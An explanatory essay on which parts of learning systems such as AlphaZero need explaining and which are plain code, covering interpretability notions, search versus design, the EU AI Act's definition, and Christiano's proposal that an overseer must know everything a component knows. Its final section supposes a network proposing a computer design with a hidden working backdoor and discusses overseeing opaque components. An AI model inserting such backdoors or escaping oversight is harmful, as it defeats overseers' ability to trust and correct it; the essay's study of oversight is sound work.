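# Which Parts of a Learning System Need Explaining, and Which Are Just Code

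## The parts of a learning system and what it means to explain one

A learning system is a computer program that people wrote only in part. Some of it is procedural code, which a programmer wrote step by step with a reason for each step. The rest is learned components, whose behaviour depends on numbers, called parameters or weights, that no programmer chose. A training procedure, itself ordinary code, adjusts these numbers until the component does well on examples or in practice. Chatbots, chess programs and robot controllers all combine procedural code with learned components. An overseer is the person or system that must judge whether such a program behaves acceptably, and it rarely has time to study every part.

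Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and receiving scores. It is a good example of a mixture of parts that need explaining and parts that are just code, because each part already has a name in the theory.

### States, actions and rewards

The agent is the program that acts, and its environment is everything it acts on. The agent receives the state, a description of the current situation, and picks an action. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number, and the loop repeats. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. The transition function takes the current state and action and gives the next state, or the probability of each possible next state.

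Suppose a robot has to get past a wall. There are three states: on the ground, on a ledge halfway up, and on the far side, where the task ends. From the ground, the robot can walk round the wall for a reward of 4 or climb to the ledge for a reward of 0, and both actions always succeed. From the ledge, it can only jump. A jump has an 80% chance of reaching the far side, for a reward of 10, and a 20% chance of dropping the robot back to the ground, for a reward of −5.

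Walking is better if only the next reward counts. But the agent aims for the largest total reward, so it needs a value function, an estimate of all the reward to come from a state or an action. Let V be the value of the ledge. Climbing always succeeds and has a reward of 0, so under a policy of always climbing, the ground has the same value as the ledge, and V = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5 + V), which gives V = 8.75. Climbing is therefore worth more than twice as much as walking. If fewer than 5 jumps in 11 succeeded, walking would be better, so nobody can justify the policy without knowing the transition function.

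A robot that doesn't know these odds can learn the value by trial. It starts with an estimate of 0 for each state. After each step, it moves its estimate for the state it just left a tenth of the way towards the reward plus its current estimate for the state where it landed. If the first jump fails, the estimate for the ledge drops to −0.5. If the second succeeds, it rises to 0.55. After enough climbs, the estimate hovers around 8.75. The update rule is a single line of code that doesn't contain this number.

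The same terms apply to training language models. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), the state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the transition appends that token to the text. A verifier, such as a program that checks answers to math problems, supplies the reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the model needs no separate policy, because its probabilities for the next token, over 32,000 to 128,000 options, already are one. The transition function is therefore a line of code that anyone can check, while the policy is the entire language model.

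### What AlphaZero consists of

A table can hold three states, but chess has about 10<sup>47</sup> and shogi, its Japanese relative, about 10<sup>71</sup>, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). A program for these games therefore needs a function that can judge positions it has never seen. DeepMind's AlphaZero, presented in 2017, learned such a function for chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes its parts.

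| Part | What it does | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Game rules | Give the legal moves and the position after each move; recognise the end of a game | People wrote them |
| Tree search | Tries out continuations from the current position, 800 per move during training | People wrote it |
| Policy and value network | Turns a position into move probabilities p and an expected result v | People chose its layout; training set its parameters |
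| Training loop | Produces games of self-play and adjusts the network's parameters | People wrote it |
| Reward | −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win | People wrote it, following the rules |

The parts depend closely on each other. In each simulated continuation, the search uses a formula to balance three preferences: for moves it has seldom tried, moves the network rates as probable, and moves that have led to high-value positions. The rules supply the position after every simulated move. The program then turns its visit counts for each first move into probabilities π and uses those to select its actual move.

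When a game ends with result z, the training loop changes the parameters θ to reduce a quantity called the loss:

l = (z − v)² − π<sup>T</sup> log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those the search produced, and the third keeps the parameters small. For chess, the loop started from random parameters and ran for about nine hours. In that time it went through 44 million games and 700,000 such adjustments, each on 4,096 positions.

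AlphaZero chooses its moves from the search's visit counts. The network's output p, often called the "policy", only steers which moves the search visits. In the strict sense, AlphaZero's policy is the combination of the search, which is procedural code, and the network, which is learned.

People also gave the program somewhat more than the rules, though no advice on how to play well. Silver and colleagues list a board-shaped layout for the network's inputs and outputs, random exploration scaled to the usual number of legal moves, and a maximum length after which chess and shogi games count as draws.

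AlphaZero's network replaced the kind of hand-made evaluation that its opponent Stockfish, a leading chess engine, then used. Stockfish judged a position by adding up features such as king safety, pawn structure and possession of both bishops, each multiplied by a weight that people had set partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* reports a thousand-game match in which AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6, while searching about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. Much of AlphaZero's chess knowledge was in its parameters rather than in features that a strong player could read and dispute. In Go, there was little hand-made knowledge to replace because, according to *Learning to Play*, no scientist had found rules of thumb that worked.

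### Four things one might want explained

A request to "explain AlphaZero" can mean several things. In one game against Stockfish, the search spent time on the pawn move 30. c6 before the program played a different pawn move, 30. d5. A spectator who asks why is asking about a single output. A chess coach might care more about what the network has learned to value across positions, which is a question about the trained function. Someone else might ask why adjusting parameters to reduce this loss should produce a strong network, which is a question about the training procedure, or why AlphaZero beats Stockfish, which is a question about the whole system, including the search.

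*From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) uses a notation that distinguishes different requests for explanation. It describes machine learning in terms of a system in the world S, data D sampled from it, a function F from inputs to outputs, a model M that computes F, and an optimisation procedure O that fits the model to the data. Each kind of interpretability is written as an arrow from what does the explaining to what needs explaining. M → ŷ explains one output ŷ from the model's internals, while {M, O} → F explains the general behaviour from the internals and the training. Someone who can only feed in new data D′ and observe the results is limited to {D′, F} → F.

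The two entries can differ, and for an overseer this is the most useful point in the scheme. Räz argues that a good explanation of an algorithm's decision may have to draw on M and O, even when it is meant for a person the algorithm has turned down, who only wants to know about that decision. People sometimes assume that such a person has no use for the algorithm's inner workings.

Räz devised the scheme for supervised learning, where a system trains on a set of correct answers. It also fits AlphaZero, with two changes. First, AlphaZero generates its own training data: positions labelled with search probabilities and game results. Second, the network's function, F, does not choose moves by itself, because a search uses its output to select each move.

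A single output also means something different for an agent than for an image classifier. The classifier treats each image separately, but an agent's next state depends on its last action, as Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021) stress in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*. The reasons for one move can therefore depend on a chain of later transitions. Asking "why 30. d5 rather than 30. c6?" helps because it narrows the answer to two branches of the search, but it leaves out whether the network's estimates on both branches were any good. Räz warns more generally that a contrast may exclude exactly the part that needed explaining.

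Writers on the subject usually call an explanation of one output local and an explanation of the whole trained function global. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, notes that global methods mostly build a surrogate, a simpler model such as a decision tree whose outputs approximate the original's. A surrogate that matched the original everywhere would make the original unnecessary, but one that matches nearly everywhere may fail in the case an overseer worries about. Local explanations, however many there are, may not explain what the system does with the next input.

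Matching a model's outputs is a weak test of an explanation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps also match. Suppose two pupils both answer 56 to seven times eight, one by repeated addition and the other from memory. An explanation based on repeated addition predicts both answers but describes only the first pupil's method. The difference shows when the numbers are larger than those the second pupil has memorised.

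Ayonrinde and Jaburi caution that "though models may think, only systems behave". They expect an explanation of a network not to fully explain what the system does when further computation surrounds the network. In AlphaZero, a perfect explanation of p and v would still leave out the 800 simulations that turn them into a move.

### Three kinds of transparency

An overseer can have complete access to a network and still understand little about it. Páez argues that nobody can verify the values in a network's hidden layers, partly because many different parameter settings would work equally well. That is true for an outsider who can only send queries, but it is too strong for a developer, who has the file of weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that researchers can read every weight exactly and intervene at any point, and still do not understand the network.

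Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, divides transparency into three notions. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. The robot at the wall is simulatable, since its policy is a comparison of two numbers. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Stockfish's old evaluation was nearly decomposable, because the weight on the two bishops was roughly what having both was worth. Stockfish was not simulatable, however, because nobody could work through 60 million positions by hand. Readable weights can also mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

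Lipton's third notion, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on previously unseen data. No such proof exists for deep networks, and six years after Lipton, Räz still considered it an open question why their training finds good solutions so reliably. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero reached similar playing strength in every independent training run. This is decent evidence that the procedure works on these games, but it leaves open whether two equally strong networks judge positions in the same way.

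Later papers use the third notion, algorithmic transparency, less precisely. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies the term to the mathematical path from input to output. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the notions as nested, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. But under Lipton's definitions, a model can be simulatable without being algorithmically transparent. For example, a random search through short formulas might find a rule simple enough for a child to apply, with no guarantee that a second search would find anything. Lipton's sense is more useful for a system like AlphaZero because it separates the training procedure from the function it produces.

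A component's type also doesn't determine how readable it is. Lipton points out that a long enough list of rules or a deep enough decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

An overseer can understand much of AlphaZero by reading its code. Anyone who knows chess can check the lines on castling against the rulebook, and the reward is just three numbers. The loss is a single line, but it shows only what training pushes the network towards, not what the network came to compute. The search is harder to classify because its instructions are plain but rely on the network's estimates throughout. In 2016, move 37 of the second game between AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo, and the Go champion Lee Sedol astonished the commentators. According to Dazeley and colleagues, David Silver, one of the researchers who built AlphaGo, could not explain the program's move until he had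 gone through its calculations. Which parts of a learning system can an overseer trust after reading their code, and which need an explanation that the code does not contain?

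## How mechanical algorithms are told apart from intelligent ones

An algorithm is mechanical if understanding the reasons for its steps is enough to trust it. Anyone who follows the reasons behind long division, for example, can see why the answer comes out right. An intelligent algorithm, such as AlphaZero's network, succeeds because of knowledge or choices that its written steps do not state. The distinction does not depend on how impressive the output is, so a pocket calculator is mechanical even though a network that barely recognises a cat counts as intelligent.

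One can classify an algorithm as mechanical or intelligent in at least three ways: by where it came from, by whether a person could carry it out on paper, or by how short a readable description of it can be. European law has a fourth test, written for regulators. Four cases show how these tests differ.

Merge sort puts a list in order by dealing its items alternately into two halves, sorting each half the same way, and merging them by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items. Given [5, 2, 8, 1], it deals out [5, 8] and [2, 1], sorts the second half into [1, 2], and merges the halves into [1, 2, 5, 8]. This works because the smallest remaining item is always at the front of one of the sorted halves.

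The second case is Monte Carlo tree search, the family that includes AlphaZero's search. In its plain form, it evaluates a position by playing random games from there to the end, and it spends more time on moves that have done well. The third is a large decision tree, which reaches an answer through yes-or-no questions. A training procedure selects all the questions from data, and a full tree with 20 questions on every path contains 1,048,575 of them. The last case is a trained network such as AlphaZero's.

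### Where the algorithm came from

*Search versus design* (Flint, 2020) distinguishes two ways of engineering. In search, people specify an objective, and an optimisation process tries many candidates and keeps those that score best. In design, people build something from materials they understand.

Design alternates between construction and factorization. Construction means putting existing parts together until something works. A programmer starting a project may write everything as one long function and run it to find out how the parts behave. Factorization means rearranging the result into pieces that each have a short description, such as "give this an objective and a starting point and it returns the optimum", so the programmer can remember the description and forget the details. With too much construction, the code becomes hard to follow and programmers start to misuse their own earlier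 work. A company that factors a system before building any of it has to guess at the descriptions.

Flint calls such a description a story, and a story is helpful if it is simple and accurate. It is accurate if people can treat the artifact as though it were that simple without being harmed or surprised. A database user, for example, thinks of rows in a table and can ignore how the computer arranges them in memory. An artifact together with a helpful story is an abstraction layer. A comprehensible artifact is an abstraction layer built from parts that are themselves comprehensible, with only a limited amount of "glue" between the parts and the whole. This limit lets a reader check even a very large system one level at a time.

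A car is comprehensible in this sense, while a living tree still isn't after centuries of study. A network that tells cats from dogs has a simple story (an image goes in, a label comes out), so it is an abstraction layer that other programs can use. But nobody knows how to divide it into parts with stories of their own, so it is not a comprehensible artifact.

Flint describes search as construction without factorization and gives two reasons why the products of search lack such stories. Trial and error works as well on a tangled candidate as on a tidy one, and tangled candidates are far more numerous. Most valid Python programs would fail a code review, and most settings of a network's parameters are presumably tangled too. Even if training began at a tidy setting, a step that improved the score would probably make it less tidy.

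The second reason is weaker than the first, because training does not pick parameters at random. Flint's review includes work by Chris Olah and colleagues, who found that a car detector in an image network combined detectors for wheels and windows. Flint also grants that natural selection has produced bodies with subsystems. Search can therefore produce some structure, but people have to work out afterwards how it works.

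Flint's main example is sorting, in a setting where a single wrong output would kill people. An engineer who knows no sorting method could train a network to sort. Training conditions are ideal, since correct examples are unlimited and the engineer knows exactly which inputs are possible. Yet any set of tests has a longest list and a largest number, and the network may fail beyond them. Flint would trust the network only after taking it apart and writing down what each piece does.

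The reason merge sort works applies to lists of every length, and a reader who knows it can also find mistakes. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, defines merge sort recursively and stops only at the empty list. But a list with one item splits into itself and an empty list, so a program that followed this definition literally would never finish. Stopping at one item as well fixes the definition.

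The stories about a system can be inaccurate even when people designed every part of it. Flint spent about five hours writing a small tool for setting up cloud projects and took notes every ten minutes. At one point the server returned the error "403 Forbidden", which usually means a lack of permission. Flint assumed that meaning without checking it and spent some time changing the login code before discovering that this server also returned the error for projects that did not exist yet.

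Algorithms can be classified by origin: people designed merge sort and tree search, while a search process produced the decision tree and the network. This test is easy to apply when one process made the whole artifact. AlphaZero combines designed parts with parts found by search, and there was a dispute over how to classify it.

### The dispute over AlphaZero

In the comments on *Reply to Paul Christiano's Inaccessible Information*, a post about the difficulty of getting trained systems to reveal what they have learned, Vaniver suggested that the advantage of search over design depends on the level at which search is used. Go programs that use search are far stronger than those that don't. But MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, which learns its own model of the game, is only somewhat stronger than AlphaZero, whose model people designed. The post's author welcomed the idea that AlphaZero is a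 hybrid of design and search.

Another participant objected that OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, would then be a hybrid too, because people designed PPO, the algorithm used to train it. Many current proposals for building advanced AI out of machine learning would also be hybrids. Perhaps AlphaZero differs because it runs a tree search while it plays, but then removing the tree search would leave a system that was "only search", which sounds absurd.

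One reply accepted that OpenAI Five is a hybrid and argued that, as far as anyone knows, only biological evolution is search at every level. Design also involves search. For example, ReLU, a simple function that many networks apply to their intermediate values, could count as the result of the research community's trial and error. It is still useful to distinguish choices learned from data during training from those that people fixed in advance, potentially for a stated reason.

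Much of the confusion comes from using "search" for two things, which the post's author distinguishes elsewhere in the same thread. The outer search looks for a system that works at all. The finished system runs the inner search, for example to find a plan. AlphaZero's tree search is an inner search that people designed, and its network is the product of an outer search. Removing the tree search leaves that product in place, so the absurdity disappears. People also designed PPO, but it runs during training and does not choose moves in a match. The origin test gives clear answers when applied to each part that runs, and "hybrid" just summarizes those answers.

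The answers can change as a system learns. A participant in the thread imagined an AI whose builders understand every part of it when it starts. The AI then reads a book, and its learning algorithm finds what it learns from the book by search, so the system is now closer to a black box. A researcher who works on hand-coded learning algorithms of this kind added that the safety problems remain very hard even when the learning algorithm is readable.

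### Whether a person could work it on paper

An overseer may have to judge an algorithm without knowing its history. One test is simulatability, which *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* defines as whether a person could work through the model in reasonable time. Barnett, in *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, objects that this test rules out too much. Anyone who could work through a powerful tree search in reasonable time could use it to beat the program, so no such search is simulatable. A commenter replied that training might one day discover a rule better than any people know and simple enough to follow. That is possible, but it wouldn't make tree search simulatable, because tree search gets its strength from the number of positions it tries.

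Barnett distinguishes two kinds of simulatability. An algorithm has decision simulatability if, for any input, a person can step through it and get the output it would give. It has theory simulatability if a person can study it for a few hours, give back the material, and then carry it out with a pen and blank paper, however long that takes.

Tree search passes the second test. Its rules fit in a person's memory, and someone who has studied them for an hour can use them to play a game, though very slowly. A network fails because its behaviour depends on more numbers than anyone could memorise, and without them a person couldn't predict what it would do. AlphaZero's search passes only in part, because a person with blank paper would get stuck at the first position that needs the network's estimates. The person could continue by using random games in place of the estimates, but that would be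 a different game-playing system.

Experiments provide a little evidence on the simpler notion. In a study with crowdworkers, *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) found that people could work through decision trees and logistic regressions (weighted sums turned into a probability) better than neural networks. Wu, Hughes and colleagues observe in *Beyond Sparsity* (2017) that even a network with a few dozen units can have too many connections for a person to step through.

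Commenters raised several objections to Barnett's distinction. A person with enough time and paper can carry out any program by hand, so one commenter proposed that the real difference is compressibility, meaning whether a much shorter description exists. Barnett agreed that the two ideas are close and suggested "practically simulatable" as a better name.

The usual measure of compressibility is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. It does not quite fit, because a short program may exist that nobody is able to find. The commenter settled on a variant, Kt complexity, which also counts running time:

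Kt(x) = min<sub>p</sub> [len(p) + log t]

Here p is a program that produces x, len(p) is its length in bits, and t is the number of steps it takes. Logarithms are to base 2, so doubling the running time adds as much to the score as one extra bit of length. A program of 1,000 bits that runs for 2<sup>40</sup> steps scores 1,040, which is better than the 2,100 scored by a program of 100 bits that needs 2<sup>2000</sup> steps.

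*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* distinguishes the size of a model from the work needed for one answer, and a large decision tree can need little work per answer. A person with the example tree in hand can reach any answer in 20 questions, but would have to remember more than a million questions to do so without it. The tree therefore has decision simulatability but lacks theory simulatability, which is the reverse of tree search. Barnett accepted that only small trees are interpretable, but the critic answered that a tree for a task like image classification will always be large if it is to be reasonably accurate.

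A clever objection is that a person could retrain the network by hand, because the training code is short and the random starting values come from a generator that a person could also learn. Barnett answered that the person would have to memorise all the training data, and that even then, retraining by hand would show only that the training procedure is transparent, when the goal is to understand the model.

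The first answer fails for AlphaZero, which generates its own data from the rules. Someone who remembered the rules, the network's layout, the training loop and the random seed could in principle play all 44 million chess games on paper and end up with the same network. The second answer holds, because that person would know where every parameter came from but still not know why the network rates one move above another. The paper test must therefore also forbid redoing the training.

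Barnett hoped that training could favour networks that are easy to inspect, and took Wu and colleagues' method, tree regularization, as a first example. During training, the method penalises a network according to the average number of questions a decision tree needs to imitate it. Ordinary training can't use this penalty directly, so the method trains a second network to estimate it, which nearly doubles the training time. The resulting networks were noticeably more accurate than decision trees trained on the same tasks.

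Flint found the method disappointing because the tree approximates only the network's outputs, and on one task the two disagreed on 10–15% of test cases. The network can outperform the tree only on the cases where they disagree.

### How short a readable description can be

The third test uses the commenters' idea of compressibility. Seiller makes it precise by defining both programs and algorithms as diagrams made of a finite set of points with arrows between them. A program's arrows carry elementary instructions of some machine, such as "move left", while an algorithm's arrows carry operations on data, such as "take the remainder". A program implements an algorithm if it can be built by replacing each of the algorithm's arrows with a piece of program that performs that arrow's operation.

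Euclid's method finds the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 by taking remainders. Dividing 48 by 18 leaves 12, dividing 18 by 12 leaves 6, and dividing 12 by 6 leaves 0, so the answer is 6. Two programs can both implement Euclid's method even if one computes each remainder by repeated subtraction and the other computes it faster some other way.

A trained network already counts as an algorithm under these definitions, since it applies a sequence of matrices to its input. Seiller considers such a description uninformative and adds a condition on length. Let f be a function that grows more slowly than n, so that f(n)/n tends to zero. A program P admits an f-succinct algorithm if it implements some algorithm A with

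size(A) ≤ f(size(P)).

If f is the square root, a program of a million bits needs a description of at most a thousand bits. Seiller shows that the share of programs of size n that admit such an algorithm tends to zero as n grows.

The proof is by counting. There are 2<sup>100</sup> strings of 100 bits but only 2,047 strings of 10 bits or fewer. If each short description leads to one program, at most 2,047 of the 2<sup>100</sup> programs can be described that briefly. That is less than one in 10<sup>26</sup>, and the share is even smaller for longer programs.

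The argument depends on a fixed procedure that turns each description into its program, an assumption Seiller mentions in passing before stating the result. Without it, one could draw a single arrow, label it "do the whole job", and replace it with any program. Every program would then implement this one-arrow algorithm, and every large program would have a succinct description. The cat-and-dog network has this kind of description, which is accurate but doesn't help anyone see how the network works. A short description counts only if the reader already understands the operations it uses.

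The result also has little bearing on any particular network, because it concerns typical programs. Useful programs are not typical, since most strings of bits do nothing of interest. Seiller concludes only that we should not expect generic parameter settings to have succinct algorithms, and leaves open whether trained networks do.

A trained network can also have a short description that does not describe how it works. If AlphaZero's training run is exactly repeatable, the training code, the rules and the seed describe the network completely, in far less space than its parameters. Kt complexity does not exclude this description, because even 2<sup>80</sup> steps of training, about 10<sup>24</sup>, add only 80 to the score. Seiller's definition does exclude it, because a program has to go through an algorithm's steps to implement it, and a network does not repeat its training when it chooses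 a move.

The length of a description also depends on who reads it. Flint proposes measuring a model by the length of its shortest description using concepts a particular person already has. For example, most adults understand "take the remainder" as one step, but a small child would need a long explanation.

Merge sort and tree search both pass this test easily, since each can be described in a paragraph. Merge sort also shows that the absolute length of the description matters more than the degree of compression, because its source code is already about as short as a description of it could be. Whether the large decision tree passes depends on its questions. Suppose its inputs are 20 switches and it answers "yes" when an odd number of them are on. Every path has to check every switch, so the tree needs all 1,048,575 questions, but one sentence describes it. A tree of the same size that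 was fitted to chance patterns in its data might have no description much shorter than the tree itself.

### The line in European law

The EU's AI Act applies to "AI systems", and its definition of the term depends on whether a system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Recital 12, part of the Act's preamble, excludes systems that follow "rules defined solely by natural persons". This exclusion resembles the test of origin, but the recital also counts logic- and knowledge-based approaches as inference, and these can use knowledge that people encoded by hand. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the definition, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the text by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

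The European Commission approved a draft of its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) on 6 February 2025 and formally issued the guidelines that July. They exclude database software that sorts or filters records, which they class as "basic data processing". They also exclude "classical heuristics", such as a chess program that uses minimax with a heuristic evaluation function. Minimax is a tree search that assumes each player will choose their best move and works backwards from scored positions. The Commission excludes such a program because it can assess a position without having learned from data.

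Elsewhere in the guidelines, however, the Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that count as AI. It also includes early expert systems for medical diagnosis, whose rules came from doctors. The Commission generally excludes systems for their limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output autonomously, but early expert systems hardly had more of that capacity than a chess program. Stockfish's old evaluation function would be even harder to classify, because automatic tuning had set some of its weights.

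A trained network is normally an AI system under the guidelines, but its use can change that. The Commission excludes machine learning models that approximate processes such as cloud physics within an established weather model. The guidelines don't mention decision trees. A tree trained on labelled examples would presumably count as an AI system, while the same tree written by hand might be excluded as a set of human rules.

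The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) criticised several of the exclusions in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). The Commission treats long-established use as a sign that a method is only basic data processing, and it excludes some learned predictors because a basic statistical rule would perform as well. ICCL argued that a method's age should be irrelevant and that the guidelines contradict the recital, under which any one of learning, reasoning or modelling is enough. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission rules out automatic classification. They are meant to settle which systems the Act covers, so an overseer can't use them to decide which parts of a system need explaining.

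### Where the tests disagree

| Case | Did people design it? | Can a person work it on paper after studying it? | Does it have a short readable description? | Is it an AI system under the EU guidelines? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge sort | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tree search | Yes | Yes, until it needs a learned estimate | Yes, apart from any learned estimate | Unclear |
| Large decision tree | No | Only if the reader finds a pattern | Only if there is a pattern | Probably, if grown from data |
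| Trained network | No | No | Unknown | Usually |

Search produced the tree for the 20 switches, but an overseer who knows the one-sentence rule can trust the tree as much as merge sort, because a computer can quickly check that it follows the rule for all 1,048,576 settings of the switches. The overseer no longer needs to know how the tree was found, so in this case its origin is a poor guide to whether it is mechanical or intelligent.

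An expert system with ten thousand medical rules is the opposite case. People wrote every rule for a reason, so it passes the test of origin. But nobody could operate it from memory, and it may have no shorter description, because its success depends on what the doctors knew. Origin still matters in practice, because an overseer can ask a doctor to justify a rule but can't ask anyone to justify a question that a training procedure picked.

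It will become harder to establish where an algorithm came from if AI systems take over design, a prospect Paul Christiano gave in the thread as the main reason for optimism about design. A reader could still check the steps of a sorting routine written by a trained network, and would need to understand the routine but not the network.

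## What an overseer must know about a component

An overseer that can't tell from the code why a component works needs to know something else about it, though rarely everything. *Towards formalizing universality* (Christiano, 2019) proposes that the overseer knows enough if it knows everything the component knows. For example, if a network proposed a computer design with a working backdoor, an overseer that met this standard would know about the backdoor too.

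The overseer can be a larger system instead of a single person. Christiano had in mind systems such as debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge, and huge teams whose members pass parts of a question to each other. It is an open question whether such a team can keep up with every program of a similar size, or whether some kinds of reasoning work but humans cannot understand them.

### Comparing what two systems know

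An observer can find out what the overseer believes by asking it. A component may answer dishonestly or not at all, so Christiano lets the observer ascribe beliefs to it in any reasonable way. For example, an observer who assumes that a chess program is trying to win might infer from its moves that it values a pawn at three tempi (a tempo is a gained turn). The observer can also consider how a component's output depends on the facts. The number 113,327 is prime. If a program outputs 1 for this number and would have output 0 had it been composite, the observer can say that the program knows it is prime. Christiano is unsure whether anyone can make this method precise, because it requires considering what would happen if a mathematical truth were false.

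Different methods give different beliefs, and Christiano doesn't choose among them. The overseer has to do at least as well as all of them.

It would be too strict to require the overseer to be more accurate on every question, because even a true piece of information makes some estimates worse. Someone who sees dark clouds should raise their estimate of the chance of rain, and will be further off if the day stays dry. Christiano therefore defines "better informed" from the point of view of an observer. Let E<sub>1</sub> stand for the overseer's estimates, E<sub>2</sub> for those ascribed to the component, and E for the observer's. Then E<sub>1</sub> dominates E<sub>2</sub> if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple piece of information Φ about the two sets of estimates,

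E[X | Φ(E<sub>1</sub>, E<sub>2</sub>)] = E[E<sub>1</sub>[X] | Φ(E<sub>1</sub>, E<sub>2</sub>)].

Dominance means that, whatever the observer learns about the two sets of estimates, their best estimate of X equals the estimate they expect from the overseer. Suppose the observer learns that the overseer's estimate of the chance that a bridge will last fifty years is 90%, and the component's is 40%. Then the observer settles on 90%. An observer who would settle on 80% must think the component's estimate reflects something the overseer missed. If the observer learns only the component's 40%, they may well become more pessimistic, but only as far as they expect the overseer to be pessimistic too.

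Dominance depends on both a system's estimates and how it arrives at them. One program may compute a result while another has the same result hard-coded as a guess, and an observer could reasonably trust only the first.

No fixed overseer can dominate every program, because there is always a larger program with more sophisticated beliefs. Christiano therefore lets the overseer grow with the computation C and writes it as A[C]. The family A is "ascription universal" if, for every C, A[C]'s answers dominate any beliefs an observer could reasonably ascribe to C. A[C] should also be only slightly more powerful than C. For example, a team with a budget of kn steps, for some constant k, should dominate any team with a budget of n steps.

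In the idealised version, A[C] depends only on the size of C. In practical versions, it also gets C as a hint, so debaters might share a network's weights and activations throughout training. Christiano doubts that any practical version would meet the standard without further ideas.

### Trust from reasons and trust from a record

People may trust a program because they understand why it should work, or only because it has worked so far. Suppose someone writes an automated mathematician that searches for proofs and outputs only those that pass a proof checker. They expect its theorems to be true before it has produced any, and a few tests are enough to catch slips in the code. By contrast, an image classifier may be found by searching through many simple programs for one that labels a training set correctly, and the only reason to trust that program is its record.

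Christiano considers the second case the hard one. The record is real evidence, so the program's intermediate results probably contain true information about a new image, such as that it has a curve typical of dogs. An overseer that ignored them would lack information the program uses. Three examples show what the overseer would have to do instead. In each, a search has found a program f that answers a set of historical questions correctly, and f then answers new ones. The overseer can see the historical questions and the steps f takes.

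In the first example, f makes short deductions from axioms, one of which is that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. The overseer can follow the deductions and calculate how well the axioms predict the historical answers. Suppose the overseer initially gives the axiom about Bob a 10% chance, and Bob was bluffing in 16 of the 20 poker hands where he twitched. If the axiom predicts a bluff in 80% of such hands, and the alternative is that twitching means nothing and Bob bluffs half the time, this record is about 47 times as likely under the axiom. The axiom's probability rises to 84%, and the overseer can now draw every conclusion that f draws from it.

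In the second case, f simulates a physical situation and reads the answer off the result. The overseer can test the physics against the record in the same way. But if f simulates a room atom by atom, and Alice and Bob are in the room, the simulation also contains a lot of information about Alice and Bob that isn't explicit in a list of atoms. To extract it, the overseer has to search for a "bridging" hypothesis that translates arrangements of atoms into facts about people. Christiano hopes this search is not much harder than the search for f, because a simulation that helps answer questions about people must already contain part of the translation.

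The third example involves reasoning that is hard to recognise as reasoning. To forecast whether the stock market will rise today, f fills in a table of numbers, A, and outputs its top-left entry. Each row and column secretly represents a proposition, and A(i, j) represents the probability that propositions i and j are both true. Proposition 0 is that the market will rise today. The table must satisfy constraints that hold for any such probabilities. For instance, if i is known to be true, then A(i, j) must equal A(j, j). f picks the table with the largest determinant among those that satisfy the constraints.

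A table with two propositions shows how this produces a forecast. Suppose proposition 1 is a known fact, such as that today is Tuesday, and proposition 2, that the market rises, has probability p. Then A(1, 1) = 1 and the other three entries equal p, so the determinant is p × 1 − p × p = p − p². This is largest at p = ½, so f forecasts even odds, which is sensible for someone who knows only the day of the week. With thousands of propositions and constraints, the forecasts could be very good, even though nothing in the code of f would refer to propositions or probabilities.

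A mathematical argument explains why such tables tend to be accurate, but Christiano doesn't think the overseer can count on finding it. The argument might be harder to find than f and much longer, and other good methods may have no such argument. The overseer has to start from f's good predictions and look for the simplest explanation. One explanation is that f happens to respect the constraints and also happens to predict well. Another is that the world tends to resemble tables with large determinants once the rows are matched with the right propositions. The second accounts for both facts, so a careful reasoner might come to prefer it and then trust the rest of the table. Christiano calls this discussion speculative. It assumes that the simplest explanation is the one people would accept on reflection, which nobody has shown.

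A program can also be too new to have a record. Suppose f designs another program, g, and uses it with little or no testing. An observer trusts g because they trust f, and f has reasons to expect g to work. An overseer that dominates f has those reasons too, which puts it in a better position to oversee g. Christiano was therefore fairly optimistic about agents that design other agents, and much more worried about opaque programs that "just work". This optimism applies only as far as f has such reasons. If f finds g by trial and error, the overseer must again judge g by its record.

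### When a good record is not enough

If every overseer had to reverse-engineer every trained component, oversight would take a great deal of work. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of these proposals, worried that it would amount to rewriting the component by hand under tight restrictions, and that a system built this way could not compete with ordinary machine learning.

Christiano replied that an overseer can use a component simply because it works. The overseer has to do more only when the component also reflects facts that the record cannot confirm. Linear regression, which fits a straight line or its equivalent to data, is an easy case. Running it is much less work than choosing the coefficients by hand, but it probably reflects no facts that its user doesn't know.

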